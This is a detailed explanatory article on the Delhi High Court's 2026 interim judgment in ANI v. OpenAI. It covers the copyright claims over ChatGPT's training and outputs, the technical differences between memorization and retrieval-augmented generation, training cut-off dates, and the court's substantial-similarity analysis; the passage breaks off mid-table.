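# Memorization and retrieval in ANI v. OpenAI: how the Delhi High Court judged ChatGPT's outputs

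## What was ANI's complaint, and how can a chatbot repeat a news article?

*ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. v. Open AI Opco LLC* (2026) is an interim judgment of the Delhi High Court in a copyright suit that Asian News International (ANI), an Indian news agency, brought in November 2024 against OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. ANI complained that OpenAI had copied its articles to train the large language models (LLMs) that generate ChatGPT's answers, and that ChatGPT repeated those articles to its users. An LLM is trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. On 24 July 2026 Justice Amit Bansal refused to restrain OpenAI while the suit continues. He held, on a first view of the evidence, that storing the articles for training was fair dealing, a use that Indian law permits without a licence, and that ANI had not shown that ChatGPT's answers came from memorized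 articles or that they copied a substantial part of ANI's wording.

The finding about answers depends on how an article's words get into a chatbot's answer. Training may have left them recoverable from the model, or software may have looked the article up a few seconds earlier. The answer can look identical either way, but the underlying copies are stored in different places and for different lengths of time.

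### The parties and the suit

ANI sells news to other news organisations. According to the law firm CMS, which tracks the case, ANI has more than 100 bureaus in India and abroad and supplies edited feeds to television channels, audio to radio stations and wire copy to newspapers and websites. Subscribers get a non-exclusive licence to publish the material commercially but may not resell it. ANI also earns advertising revenue from its own website, YouTube channel and social media accounts, and that income depends on how many people visit them. Because ANI syndicates its stories, a single story may appear word for word on many newspapers' websites at once, which matters a good deal for the technical argument.

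In its plaint, the document that sets out a plaintiff's case in an Indian court, ANI described an archive built over five decades. According to ThePrint's *ANI vs OpenAI*, ANI accused OpenAI of keeping its works in ChatGPT's memory indefinitely and of duplicating them, "often verbatim". It also complained that ChatGPT had summarised a made-up interview with the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi on ANI's podcast, on which he had never appeared. ANI alleged unjust enrichment and unfair competition as well, but its copyright case consisted of two claims. The training claim is that OpenAI infringed copyright by copying and storing ANI's articles to train its models. The output claim, which the court also calls the reproduction claim, is that ChatGPT's answers reproduce those articles.

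On 3 October 2024, the month before it sued, ANI offered OpenAI a licence to its content for 7.5 million US dollars. OpenAI already had agreements with the Associated Press, the Financial Times and Condé Nast, and ANI argued that by signing them OpenAI had recognised that other publishers held the rights it was denying ANI. ANI wants the court to permanently ban OpenAI from using its material, make it delete what it has stored, and award damages of 2 crore rupees (20 million), according to Hindustan Times' *Delhi HC's OpenAI-ANI ruling*.

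ANI's more urgent demands appear in the Delhi High Court's *ANI Media Pvt Ltd v. Open AI Inc & Anr* (2024), the first order in the suit, dated 19 November 2024. ANI wanted the court to stop OpenAI at once from storing, publishing or reproducing its works, and to cut off ChatGPT's access to them wherever ANI or its subscribers had published them. Justice Bansal was not inclined to make any interim order that day, since the matter was complex, according to Informist's *Delhi HC summons OpenAI on copyright infringement suit by ANI* (2024). He framed four issues instead:

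- whether storing ANI's material for training infringes its copyright
- whether using the material to generate answers does
- whether OpenAI has a fair dealing defence
- whether Indian courts can hear the case at all, given that OpenAI's servers are in the United States

He also appointed the advocate Adarsh Ramanujan and the law professor Arul George Scaria as *amici curiae*, independent advisers to the court. Scaria thought that storing articles for training did not infringe copyright, while Ramanujan thought it did unless an exception applied.

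Six outside bodies then joined the argument, but only on the legal issues. The Federation of Indian Publishers, the Digital News Publishers Association and the Indian Music Industry supported ANI. The Broadband India Forum, the think tank IGAP Project and the start-up Flux Labs supported OpenAI. The news publishers' association's members include the Times Group, The Hindu and Hindustan Times, according to Bar and Bench's *OpenAI did not violate copyright laws by using ANI news*. Much of the Indian press that covers this case therefore also has a stake in it.

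The court heard submissions on 21 days between February 2025 and March 2026, and the judgment runs to 135 pages. OpenAI lost on jurisdiction because ANI has its principal office in Delhi and the judge regarded storage on American servers as only the last step in a process that starts with access to works from India. Everything he decided is provisional and does not bind the court at trial. Hindustan Times reported 11 September 2026 as the start date for hearings in the main suit.

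### What ANI had to show

An interim injunction restrains a party until the trial is over. Because a judge decides on it before witnesses have given evidence, Indian courts require three conditions, which the Supreme Court of India calls the triple test in *State of Kerala v. Union of India* (2024). Verdictum's *Plaintiff Has To Establish A Stronger Case For Mandatory Injunction* gives the definitions from that case. First, the plaintiff needs a prima facie case, meaning that it is likely to win in the end on the material so far. Second, the balance of convenience must favour the plaintiff, meaning that a refusal would hurt it more than an order would inconvenience the defendant. Third, the plaintiff must face irreparable injury without the order. In a 2025 ruling that Verdictum also reported, the Supreme Court explained irreparable injury as harm that damages could not adequately compensate,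 and required the plaintiff to meet all three conditions together. In intellectual property cases, the Delhi High Court weighs the public interest as a fourth factor.

ANI met none of the conditions for an injunction. Its own licence offer counted against it, because a claimant that has named a price has more or less conceded that money would be an adequate remedy. ANI also produced no evidence of lost subscribers, and it had not blocked OpenAI's crawlers (the programs that collect web pages), though it could have. The judge weighed the growth of Indian LLMs and the convenience of millions of ChatGPT users in India against ANI's case. Because ANI had to meet every condition, and better examples of copied answers would have satisfied only the first, the court might still have refused an injunction.

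### What copyright protects

Copyright is a set of exclusive rights over a work. This case centres on the reproduction right, under which only the owner, or someone with the owner's licence, may copy the work or a substantial part of it in any material form. Indian law expressly counts electronic storage as reproduction, and Justice Bansal read the statute as making no distinction between temporary and permanent storage. A separate right covers communication to the public, which is roughly making a work available other than by handing out physical copies. Anyone who does one of these acts without a licence infringes, unless the act is on the statute's list of permitted acts, which includes fair dealing.

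Copyright covers expression and leaves facts free. Take an invented sentence from an invented ANI report:

*The Karwar ferry crept into harbour on Tuesday night, eleven hours late and short of one anchor.*

Nobody can own the facts in the article, so a rival may write that a ferry reached Karwar on Tuesday, eleven hours late, after losing an anchor at sea. ANI can protect the way its reporter expressed those facts across the article as a whole, including the choice to say the ferry "crept" and to leave the missing anchor until the end. Changing a few words would not be enough to avoid infringement. The test is substantial similarity, which means likeness in protected expression great enough to count as copying the work or a substantial part of it.

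### Down the first route: training

Suppose the ferry story appears on ANI's site and on forty subscribers' sites. A crawler visits some of these pages and copies their text. OpenAI uses a crawler named GPTBot to collect training data, and a site owner can block it with robots.txt, a small file of instructions for crawlers. Developers also use ready-made collections of web pages such as Common Crawl. Software then filters out low-quality and harmful text. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, it also looks for duplicates to remove.

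The next step is tokenization, in which the software splits the text into tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks) and uses a table to replace each with a number. "Karwar" might be split into "Kar" and "war". The same table can convert the numbers back into the exact text, so a tokenized dataset still contains the whole article, stored as numbers.

Training proper is a guessing exercise on a huge scale. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that represents it, and from the tokens so far computes a probability for every possible next one. After "The Karwar ferry crept into" it might assign "harbour" a probability of 0.02. The training software compares this with the word that really came next and computes an error, usually

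*loss = −ln(p)*

where *p* is the probability that the model assigned to the correct token. At 0.02 the loss is about 3.9; at 0.99 it is about 0.01. The software then shifts each of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions, a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

*new value = old value − η × slope of the loss*

Here η is a small step size, and the slope measures how the loss would change if that one parameter changed. Training then moves on to the next stretch of text. OpenAI speaks of trillions of words, so seeing the ferry text once usually leaves very little that is specific to it. The model builds up general patterns instead, such as that the name of a place is likely after "crept into".

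A model sometimes memorizes particular training text, which means it retains the text in its parameters and can reproduce it verbatim or nearly so. If a model is given the first four words of the ferry sentence, and each word counts as one token, it has thirteen left to generate. If it assigns each correct word a probability of one half, the chance of getting all thirteen is 1 in 8,192. If repeated training has raised each probability to 0.99, the chance is about 88 per cent.

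Repetition is one cause of memorization. In a post answering a lawsuit by The New York Times, OpenAI (2024) called memorization a rare failure of the learning process that is more common when pieces of the same content appear on many public websites. ANI relied on this point, since a news agency syndicates the same text to many websites. This is a good argument that its articles are more likely to be memorized, but it doesn't establish that a model memorized any particular one, and removing duplicates from the training data makes memorization less likely. Ramanujan pointed to a second cause, unusual pieces of information for which the training data offers no general pattern, such as a ferry arriving with an anchor missing rather than just arriving late.

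After this, the developer trains the model further on instructions paired with good responses, so that it answers questions usefully and avoids harmful output. When a user types a prompt, the model computes probabilities for the next token, software picks one at random according to those probabilities, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. Regurgitation is the appearance of memorized training text, such as the ferry sentence, in an answer. OpenAI says it has measures to prevent this, so an answer without memorized text is weak evidence that the parameters hold none.

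ANI described this last stage slightly inaccurately when it told the court that "detokenization", the conversion of tokens back into readable text, reconstructs the training data. Detokenization only converts the tokens the model has generated, and it works the same way on a sentence nobody has ever written. The model also does not look articles up in a "vector database", a phrase both sides used. Each vector it starts from corresponds to a token, which is why OpenAI compared the vectors to a dictionary. When the model reproduces a passage word for word, the cause is its parameters as a whole.

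### Down the second route: retrieval

Now suppose the ferry docked last night, long after the model's training ended, and a user asks ChatGPT why it was late. ChatGPT can answer using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means fetching outside documents in response to a question and giving them to the model as material for its answer.

The software around the model first turns the question into a search. OpenAI has a separate crawler for search, OAI-SearchBot, which helps ChatGPT find and link to websites and does not collect text for training, according to Axios' *What OpenAI knows about you* (2024). Search services generally build an index in advance, so the index may already contain some copy of the ferry story before anyone asks about it. The software then picks promising pages, fetches their text and selects the relevant passages.

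Those passages go into the model's context, the text it processes for this one answer, along with the user's question and OpenAI's instructions. The model still works by predicting the next token, but the ferry sentence is now part of its input. "Harbour" can become a very likely continuation of "crept into" simply because the same words appear a few hundred tokens earlier. The model's parameters don't change. Depending on the user's request and on how OpenAI has trained and instructed it, the model can quote the sentence, paraphrase it or summarize the whole report in a line. ChatGPT adds links to the pages it used.

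In one of ANI's own examples, ChatGPT answered a request for the latest updates from ANI's website with four one-sentence items, each marked "ANI News", and suggested visiting the site for more.

Retrieval therefore doesn't depend on repetition or luck. It can put an hour-old article, verbatim if the system allows it, into the answer of a model whose training ended years earlier. Justice Bansal described RAG as a feature of LLMs and said he would use "LLM" and "ChatGPT" interchangeably. This does little harm when discussing training, but it blurs the distinction between model and product in retrieval, where the product OpenAI has built around the model does the searching and fetching.

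### Where the copies are

| Stage | What exists of the ferry sentence | For how long | Under whose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Full text on ANI's site and subscribers' sites | Until the publisher removes it | ANI and its subscribers |
| Training data | Full text, first as words and then as token numbers | OpenAI's stated limit is what is "reasonably necessary" | OpenAI, plus the compiler of any outside collection |
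| Parameters | No separate file; if memorized, enough information to generate the sentence | The life of the model | OpenAI |
| Search index | Full text or extracts, depending on the service | Until the operator updates or deletes the entry | The search operator |
| Context | The exact passages fetched | One answer, or the rest of the conversation | OpenAI |
| Answer | Whatever wording the model has repeated | As long as someone keeps the conversation | OpenAI and the user |

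The parties disagreed most about the training data and the parameters. OpenAI admitted storing ANI's works at least temporarily during training. It also opposed deleting its training data, arguing that American law required it to preserve the data, so the raw copies may well be kept after they are no longer useful.

OpenAI says its models' parameters contain no copies of their training data, and compares ChatGPT to a teacher who can explain a subject without having memorized the books. This is a fair description of how a model treats most text, but it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's admission in 2024 that memorization happens. A model that can generate a passage word for word must hold the information needed to do so, whether or not that legally counts as a copy.

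Blocking a site also affects training and retrieval differently. OpenAI put ANI's domain on a blocklist in October 2024, which by its counsel's account keeps the site out of future training. The blocklist does not change parameters already trained. A block on retrieval can take effect almost at once, when the software stops fetching the pages and deletes any stored text. OpenAI later told the court that it had blocked ANI's site from ChatGPT's search function too. Neither block covers the forty subscribers' sites that carry the same ferry story. ANI raised this, and the judge replied that subscribers were free to block OpenAI themselves.

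A single answer can also draw on both routes. The Delhi High Court recognised this when it described RAG as a process in which the model uses "both training data and external information". In the ferry case, the fetched page would supply the delay and the anchor. The parameters might supply the fact that Karwar is on the coast of Karnataka and possibly a memorized phrase from an older report about the same boat. A link under the answer identifies a page that the software consulted, but it doesn't show where each sentence came from, and the wording usually doesn't either. Publication dates sometimes reveal the source, as they did here, because the articles that ANI put forward as examples had all appeared after the training cut-off, the date after which no new text entered the models' training data.

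## Why did ANI's examples fail to show memorization?

ANI's examples came from news published in August and September 2024. By then OpenAI had long finished collecting the training text for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the models available to ANI before it sued, so neither model could have memorized those articles. Justice Bansal reached this conclusion in paragraphs 82 and 83 of the judgment, after six paragraphs on how much language models memorize. His conclusion is sound, but his explanation of where ChatGPT's answers came from is weaker, and the dates don't rule out memorization of older stories in ANI's archive.

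### What the parties and the advisers said

ANI argued that OpenAI's models retain copies of their training text and rebuild them when a user asks a question. The Digital News Publishers Association, which supported ANI, argued that a model that can repeat a distinctive passage word for word must have kept it. The Indian Music Industry pointed to OpenAI's admission that regurgitation happens. The publishers' inference is sound if the passage was in the training data and the model had no other source for it, such as a web search. ANI's examples did not meet the first condition and probably did not meet the second.

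OpenAI replied that it does not design or train its models to duplicate text, that regurgitation is a "rare glitch" it is working to fix, and that ANI had not identified any case involving its own articles. It also filed a document to show that different users get different answers to the same prompt. Random sampling makes most answers vary, but a strongly memorized passage will come out in much the same words for most users who prompt the model with its opening. The varying answers therefore suggest only that these prompts did not bring out strongly memorized text, and other prompts might.

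Arul George Scaria, one of the two *amici curiae*, thought that most answers do not infringe, because models mainly use copyrighted works to learn patterns. He accepted that memorization sometimes leads to outputs identical or similar to the training data, mostly in "extraction attacks", which are deliberate attempts to get training data out of a model. Citing the legal scholar Matthew Sag, he told the court that such attacks had revealed memorization in about 0.03 per cent of sample images, mostly images that appeared more than 100 times in the training data.

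The figure is a poor guide to ANI's case, although the judge emphasised this passage. It is a rate for one sample of pictures and does not carry over to news text. Even a low rate can amount to a good deal of copying when the archive is large. For example, 0.03 per cent of a million articles would be 300 articles. The finding about duplicates is more relevant, and it helps ANI because its stories appear on many websites at once.

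In summarising Scaria, Justice Bansal wrote that memorization mostly occurs when someone specifically tries to generate infringing outputs. This confuses memorization, which happens during training, with its detection. The IGAP Project, which supported OpenAI, went further and blamed regurgitated text solely on user manipulation. If that were right, a model that no user had manipulated would contain no memorized text.

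The other *amicus*, Adarsh Ramanujan, separated two claims that ANI had treated as one. At first view, he found the claim that the models keep all their raw training data untenable, because an LLM is a set of mathematical functions that predict from patterns and does not need a permanent archive. But he thought it possible that the models had memorized parts of ANI's works, and he argued that delivering memorized text to users would infringe copyright even if OpenAI had not intended the memorization. The judge recorded these arguments among the submissions. In his own analysis, at paragraph 79, he repeated the point about raw data and the general conditions that make memorization more likely, but left out the possibility that the models had memorized parts of ANI's works.

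### Evidence borrowed from a case about Llama

The judgment describes no systematic test of OpenAI's models on ANI's older articles. In paragraph 80, Justice Bansal quoted a long passage on regurgitation from *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in a case where thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Although the passage names Meta and Llama, he attributed it to *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by authors against the company that makes the chatbot Claude. The Delhi High Court corrected the reference on 27 July 2026, three days after the judgment. The correction did not change the reasoning.

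According to the passage, Meta had trained its models further to stop them from memorizing and outputting certain text. Meta's expert then tried adversarial prompts, which were designed to make the models output the words of the authors' books. No model produced more than 50 words and punctuation marks from the books. The authors' expert got 50 in 60 per cent of her tests of the Llama model most prone to regurgitation. She testified that Llama could not reproduce any significant percentage of the books.

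Justice Bansal concluded that even the expert for the authors who sued Meta could extract only insignificant amounts of text. A commentary on Mondaq, a legal analysis website, mistakenly describes this person as an expert for ANI.

We can't infer much from this about GPT-4 and Indian news, because the precautions were specific to Meta and the works were books. Fifty words and punctuation marks are a trivial part of a novel but close to a sixth of a 300-word news report, so an amount that was insignificant in California might be significant in Delhi. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also stressed that courts must decide cases on the evidence the parties present, and that Meta won because these particular plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments and failed to build a record for the right one.

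### The dates

A model can memorize only text that was in its training data. The Delhi High Court recorded as undisputed that training ended in April 2022 for GPT-4 and in April 2024 for GPT-4o. The judge then listed eight ANI articles with their dates, and even the earliest appeared more than three months after GPT-4o's cut-off. That article, from 9 August 2024, reports how the mother of the javelin thrower Neeraj Chopra celebrated his Olympic silver medal and praised the Pakistani winner, Arshad Nadeem. In another, from 6 September, the politician Omar Abdullah recalls the hijacking of flight IC 814. The latest, from 30 September, is about India's prospects against Pakistan in women's cricket.

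The number of examples varies within the judgment. OpenAI's counsel spoke of 14 works, the plaint contains nine illustrations, and the judge's table lists eight titles. The table omits the ninth illustration, in which ANI asked ChatGPT for the latest updates from ANI's website and got four items based on four separate stories. The eight titles and four stories make 12, and the judge did not explain the other two. The difference probably doesn't matter, because OpenAI's counsel dated all 14 works to August or September 2024 and said that ANI admitted they came after April 2024.

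The cut-offs in the judgment differ from those in two pages of OpenAI's developer documentation, *GPT-4* and *GPT-4o*, and in a comparison of the models by the trade publication TechTarget.

| Model | Release | Cut-off in the judgment | Cut-off in OpenAI's documentation | Cut-off in TechTarget's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | April 2022 | 1 December 2023 | September 2021 |
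| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | April 2024 | 1 October 2023 | October 2023 |

The cut-off date OpenAI gives for GPT-4 is almost nine months after the model's release, so it cannot describe the original version. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Turbo* page gives the same date for that later model, and OpenAI may have copied the date from one page to the other. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that on 29 January 2025 the company moved the cut-off of the GPT-4o version in ChatGPT from November 2023 to June 2024. ANI had sued two months earlier, and even the June 2024 cut-off would have been too early to include its articles.

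TechnoLlama's *Llama in India*, a blog post on the judgment, also notes the conflicting dates and concludes that OpenAI had trained none of the relevant models after the articles appeared. The release dates support this conclusion even without the training cut-offs, since a model released in May cannot have been trained on a newspaper article published that August.

GPT-4o could have memorized these articles only if OpenAI trained it again after release. The release notes list updates to the model on 12 August and 3 September 2024, and the August entry mentions "adding good data" as part of the company's routine work on it. Of the eight articles in the table, only the one about Chopra's mother is older than these updates, and it was three days old at the first of them. OpenAI could conceivably have trained on the article in that time, and the model could have memorized it, but there is no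 evidence of this, and ANI did not argue it. OpenAI also gives November 2023 as the model's cut-off for the whole period up to January 2025.

So ANI's examples fail to show memorization whichever cut-off dates are used, but the dates could matter at trial if ANI brings older examples. The court's date puts an ANI story from January 2024 inside GPT-4o's training period, while OpenAI's published dates put it outside. For GPT-4, the court's date is the earlier one, so a story from January 2023 falls outside the training period on that date but inside it on the date in OpenAI's documentation. Stories from before September 2021 would avoid the dispute because they predate all of these cut-offs.

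### Where did the answers come from?

If the models had not memorized the articles, ChatGPT must have had another way to discuss them. In paragraph 84, Justice Bansal inferred that an LLM is using RAG whenever it refers to information it was not trained on. He thought ANI's examples were "in the nature of live links, perhaps reflecting RAG technique". In his conclusion in paragraph 271, he drops the "perhaps" and refers to outputs that ChatGPT generated using RAG.

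He was very probably right about the two examples he examined closely. In the ninth illustration, ChatGPT listed four recent events, including bail for the politician Durgesh Pathak and a court notice on a petition by the wrestler Bajrang Punia, and each matched an ANI story. A model is very unlikely to invent four current events correctly. In the example about Chopra's mother, ChatGPT gave part of a quotation that ANI had translated from Hindi, and neither of ANI's two prompts contained it. According to *ANI v OpenAI*, a commentary on the hearings, ANI itself argued that ChatGPT's web search infringed its rights and drew readers away from it, although it had not pleaded this in the plaint.

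The general rule is too broad, though. ChatGPT can also make up an answer about material it wasn't trained on, as ANI complained it did with an interview that Rahul Gandhi never gave. The Reuters Institute, which studies journalism, asked ChatGPT for the latest headlines from various news outlets. Around 3 per cent of the outputs contained real stories that could only be found on a different outlet's site, and a further 3 per cent were too vague to match to any story. Such errors seem fairly uncommon, but a court cannot assume that every answer about a recent event is based on a retrieved page.

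The user may also supply the material. If a prompt contains a headline or a quotation, the model can repeat those words without a search. The judge reproduced ANI's prompts for only two of the nine illustrations, so his reasoning does not rule this out for the other seven.

A model can also give information that appears in an article without having trained on that article. The hijacking of IC 814 happened in 1999, and any large collection of web text will include a lot about it. A model trained on text up to 2022 could write a plausible paragraph about the choices facing Abdullah's father, then chief minister of Jammu and Kashmir, without access to the September 2024 interview. That answer would come from training, though not from ANI's article, and might even contain phrases memorized from older reports.

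If ChatGPT did fetch a page, it may have come from the site of an ANI subscriber, since dozens of them may have published the same story. The judge assumed that the text came from ANI's own website.

An earlier dispute shows how hard it is to tell from an answer alone whether ChatGPT memorized the text or retrieved it. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copied articles, OpenAI treated the copies as regurgitated training data. But The Next Web (2024) quoted Daniel Jeffries of the AI company Stability AI, who thought that retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) had "almost certainly" produced them. In ANI's case, OpenAI's records of the conversations would be much better evidence than the wording of the answers, if they show whether ChatGPT ran a search and which pages it opened.

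### What the dates leave open

In paragraph 124, Justice Bansal held that ANI's examples could not support a case of memorization because they came after the models' training. He therefore refused, at this stage, to accept that OpenAI permanently stores training data in order to memorize and regurgitate ANI's works, and added that these were at best disputed questions for trial. His refusal to accept the claim of permanent storage means only that ANI had not proved it. Whether OpenAI keeps its datasets after training depends on what is on its servers, which can't be determined from the publication date of an article about the Olympics.

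The judge nevertheless relied on ANI's failure to establish memorization when he decided, at paragraph 241, that OpenAI had used the articles only for training. This was one of his reasons for calling the training fair.

Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment* accurately reports that the output claim failed on the evidence and that memorization remains an issue for trial. TechnoLlama overstates the effect of the training dates when it calls them a "killing blow" for the claims about outputs. The dates rule out memorization as the explanation for any copying in these answers, but an answer built from a retrieved page can also copy that page, so the judge still had to compare the wording.

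ANI told the court that its examples were only illustrations and that there were many more. OpenAI objected that the court could not make a speculative finding about works ANI had not identified. OpenAI had the better argument, because ANI owns the archive and anyone can use ChatGPT. ANI could have typed in the first lines of stories from 2019 and recorded how the model continued them.

ANI also had good reason to expect results from older stories because, as it had argued, syndication repeats them across many news sites. Justice Bansal never answered that argument. He discussed subscribers' websites only in paragraph 263, where he considered blocking crawlers, which has no effect on text already memorized. OpenAI had described the kind of article most at risk in its reply to The New York Times, where it wrote that the regurgitated texts in that case appeared to be years old and to have spread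 across several third-party websites. ANI must have thousands of stories like that, but it gave the court articles from the previous few weeks.

Older examples might not have shown memorization either. According to PPC Land, the plaintiffs' experts in the American news publishers' litigation against OpenAI used more than 250 million prompts and obtained partial regurgitation from fewer than 2.6 per cent of the works. If ANI's stories were regurgitated at the same rate, nine chosen at random would have about a four in five chance of including no regurgitated story. ANI would have to test hundreds of old, widely syndicated stories and exclude web search, as the plaintiff did in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German case about song lyrics.

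## Why did the court find no substantial copying in ChatGPT's answers?

Even without memorization, ChatGPT could have copied the wording of the pages it fetched, so Justice Bansal (2026), in *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. Versus Open AI Opco LLC*, compared its answers with ANI's articles. He examined two of the nine illustrations in the plaint. In one, ChatGPT had repeated part of a quotation, which he thought belonged to the woman quoted. In the other, it had reworded four headlines. He found no substantial similarity in either, and he was probably right. But some of his reasoning, especially his comparison of whole works, could excuse real copying in a case with better evidence.

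### The test for copying

The leading Indian case is *R.G. Anand v. Delux Films* (1978), in which the owner of a play sued the makers of a film. The Supreme Court of India held that nobody can own an idea, a theme, a plot or a historical fact, so some similarities between works on the same subject don't count as copying. A defendant infringes by taking the form, manner, arrangement and expression of the earlier work. This includes a "literal imitation" with a few variations, but not a work that treats the same theme differently. The safest test, according to the court, is whether someone who has read or watched both works would clearly think the later one was a copy. The court also required clear and cogent evidence, because it regarded infringement as piracy.

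In the invented ferry example, suppose ChatGPT wrote that the boat "crept into port on Tuesday night, eleven hours behind time and short of an anchor". That sentence keeps the reporter's verb and the order of the details, and changes only a few words. "A lost anchor delayed the Karwar ferry by eleven hours" gives the same news with its own wording and structure.

A second Supreme Court case, *Eastern Book Company v. D.B. Modak*, determines how much of an article counts as ANI's expression. A law publisher had sued the sellers of CD-ROMs that contained its edited versions of court judgments. The Supreme Court rejected the "sweat of the brow" doctrine, under which labour alone is enough for copyright. It required more than trivial skill and judgment, with a "flavour of creativity". ANI therefore gains no rights over facts by paying to send a reporter to find them. Justice Bansal supported this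 with *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), a case about a telephone directory in which the US Supreme Court held that the first person to report a fact has discovered it, not created it.

He also discussed the merger doctrine, under which expression loses protection when there are very few ways to express the underlying idea or fact. He relied on *Syndicate of the Press of the University of Cambridge v. B.D. Bhandari* (2011), a Delhi High Court decision that illustrated the doctrine with an American dispute over a jewelled bee pin. Anyone may make a bee pin, and there are a limited number of ways to make one look like a bee. Arul George Scaria, one of the court's two independent advisers, argued that because of this doctrine news should get thin protection or none.

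The judge didn't adopt that view. He concluded in paragraph 97 that copyright in news covers the form and manner of expression and not the facts, which was already the law without the merger doctrine. *ANI v OpenAI*, a commentary on the judgment, finds this puzzling, since he then compared the texts for substantial similarity in the ordinary way and never used the doctrine. The doctrine would have helped him with both examples he examined.

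### The interview with Neeraj Chopra's mother

ANI's counsel argued only one illustration at the hearings, the interview that Chopra's mother, Saroj Devi, gave ANI after his Olympic silver medal.

ANI's first prompt asked what she had told the media about the Pakistani gold medallist, Arshad Nadeem. ChatGPT replied with a paraphrase. Justice Bansal accepted that the paraphrase had the same essence as ANI's report, because both described the same interview, but found that ChatGPT had used its own expression and added its own commentary. ANI then typed, "Please try to tell me exactly what she said". ChatGPT gave part of a quotation that also appeared in ANI's article, but put it in its own context and added an explanatory paragraph that ANI had not written.

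The paraphrase is the easier of the two answers to defend. Under *R.G. Anand*, a later writer may report the same facts differently. The start-up Flux Labs, which supported OpenAI, pointed out that ChatGPT summarised ANI's interviews in its own words and in the third person. ANI replied that a chatbot applies no mind and merely rearranges ANI's text, so its answers were at best adaptations. Adaptation is a separate right under Indian copyright law, but the judge did not answer this argument, because he addressed only reproduction and communication to the public when he rejected the output claim.

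The second answer is harder because part of it did match ANI's text. The judge excused the match because the shared words were only part of a quotation and belonged to Saroj Devi. He also noted that ANI's article was much longer than the extract in the plaint, and that ChatGPT had reproduced none of the rest.

### The request for her exact words

Justice Bansal called the second prompt adversarial because the word "exactly" showed that ANI was trying to make ChatGPT reproduce its text. He took his definition, "carefully designed inputs that manipulate model outputs", from a technical paper on detecting such prompts.

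ANI's request hardly fits the description of an adversarial prompt. Anyone who reads a paraphrase of a remark may want to know what the speaker really said, and a careful journalist would ask. *ANI v OpenAI* also says the label fits poorly, because an adversarial prompt normally contains instructions to bypass a model's safeguards or uses repetition to weaken them. The judge described ANI's prompts as "fairly detailed, repeated", but the two he quoted from this conversation are 13 and 9 words long, and the second is a follow-up question.

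OpenAI had a better example of manipulation in an earlier filing. According to BOOM, an Indian fact-checking website, OpenAI argued there that ANI had prompted ChatGPT with verbatim extracts from ANI's own article. When a chatbot repeats text the user has just typed, that proves very little. But neither of the prompts about Saroj Devi contains an extract from the article.

The label also makes more sense for memorization than for retrieval. A researcher may have to work hard to get a model to reproduce memorized text, and the effort required gives some indication of how likely ordinary users are to see that text. When ChatGPT has fetched a page, the words are already in the model's context, and a user who writes "exactly" is only asking it to quote rather than paraphrase.

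TechnoLlama gives the best reply on the judge's behalf, that ANI asked for an exact copy and still didn't get one. Justice Bansal likewise reasoned in paragraph 119 that if a user who tries to obtain a substantial reproduction fails, users who aren't trying are even less likely to obtain one. On this reading, the label strengthens the finding but doesn't decide it. He did not hold that a copy is lawful whenever someone has prompted for it.

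He did, however, use the label to distinguish *GEMA v. OpenAI* (2025), where the prompts were simple and the Munich Regional Court held OpenAI liable because ChatGPT reproduced German song lyrics. Thyagarajan reported in *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* that the Munich court held that simple prompts do not transfer liability to the user, which leaves open whether more elaborate prompts do. The earlier *ANI v OpenAI*, on the hearings, argued that most regurgitation follows adversarial prompting, so a user who publishes the result may be liable. The *ANI v OpenAI* commentary on the judgment proposes that the developer be liable if simple prompts produce copies, and that the user be liable if they deliberately get around adequate safeguards. That division is sensible, but under it ANI's request counts as a simple prompt, because ANI did not get around any safeguards.

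ThePrint's *ANI v OpenAI exposes gaps in India's copyright law* (2026) warns that a court that distrusts pointed questions may leave copyright owners with no way to prove copying, because they can rarely see training data or chat logs and so have to test the product. This is a legitimate worry for future cases, but the article overstates the damage in this one when it suggests that ANI's prompting weakened its case. The partial quotation would have been just as short if ChatGPT had produced it without being asked for it.

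### Who owns a quotation?

Under section 17(cc) of the Copyright Act, a person who delivers an address or speech in public is the first owner of the copyright in it. Justice Bansal applied its "underlying principle" to the interview and concluded, in paragraph 106, that Saroj Devi owned the copyright in her words. ANI had filed a sample contract that gave it the copyright in interviews its own staff obtained, but it had no evidence that she had assigned her rights to ANI.

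An interview is not obviously an address delivered in public. Rediff (2024) reported that the mother "told the media" much the same thing in Khandra, the family's village. This suggests that she spoke to a group of reporters rather than in private, though it may have been a separate occasion. Even so, answering reporters' questions about her son is not giving a speech. The judge seems to have recognized this difficulty, because he relied on the principle rather than the words of the section.

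ANI gains little even if section 17(cc) does not apply. Section 17 starts from a general rule that the author of a work is its first owner, and Saroj Devi has a better claim to be the author of her sentences than the agency that recorded them. ANI therefore needed its own right in the report, and it relied on *Walter v. Lane* (1900), in which the House of Lords held that a reporter who took down a public speech had copyright in the published report. Section 17(cc) is not a complete answer to that argument, because a speaker can own the speech while the reporter owns the report. The better answer, which the judge also gave, is that *Walter v. Lane* rewarded labour and *Modak* had since rejected labour as the test. Accurate transcription takes effort but usually not much judgment.

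ANI had also translated Saroj Devi's words from Hindi, and it claimed that OpenAI had infringed its exclusive right to translate the interview. Justice Bansal held that this right, too, belonged to her. That answers the claim ANI made, but any infringement would have come from repeating ANI's English, not from translating the Hindi afresh. ANI would have done better to claim copyright in its English text. Under *Modak*, a derivative work, meaning one based on an earlier work, is protected if it shows enough skill and judgment. A translation can qualify, but the judge never decided whether ANI's did.

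Press coverage gives some idea of how much skill these sentences required. Free Press Journal's *Gold Uska Hai, Wo Humare Ghar Ka Hai* (2024) printed some of her Hindi remarks to ANI with an English version. Sportstar (2024) and The News International's *Arshad bhi mera beta hai* (2024) also quoted her remarks to ANI in English, but with different wording.

| Version | On the silver medal | On Nadeem |
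|---|---|---|
| Hindi, in Free Press Journal | "Silver bhi hamaare liye gold ke barabar hai" | "Woh bhi hamaare hee bacche hain" |
| English, in Free Press Journal | "Even silver medal is equivalent to gold" | "is also my child" |
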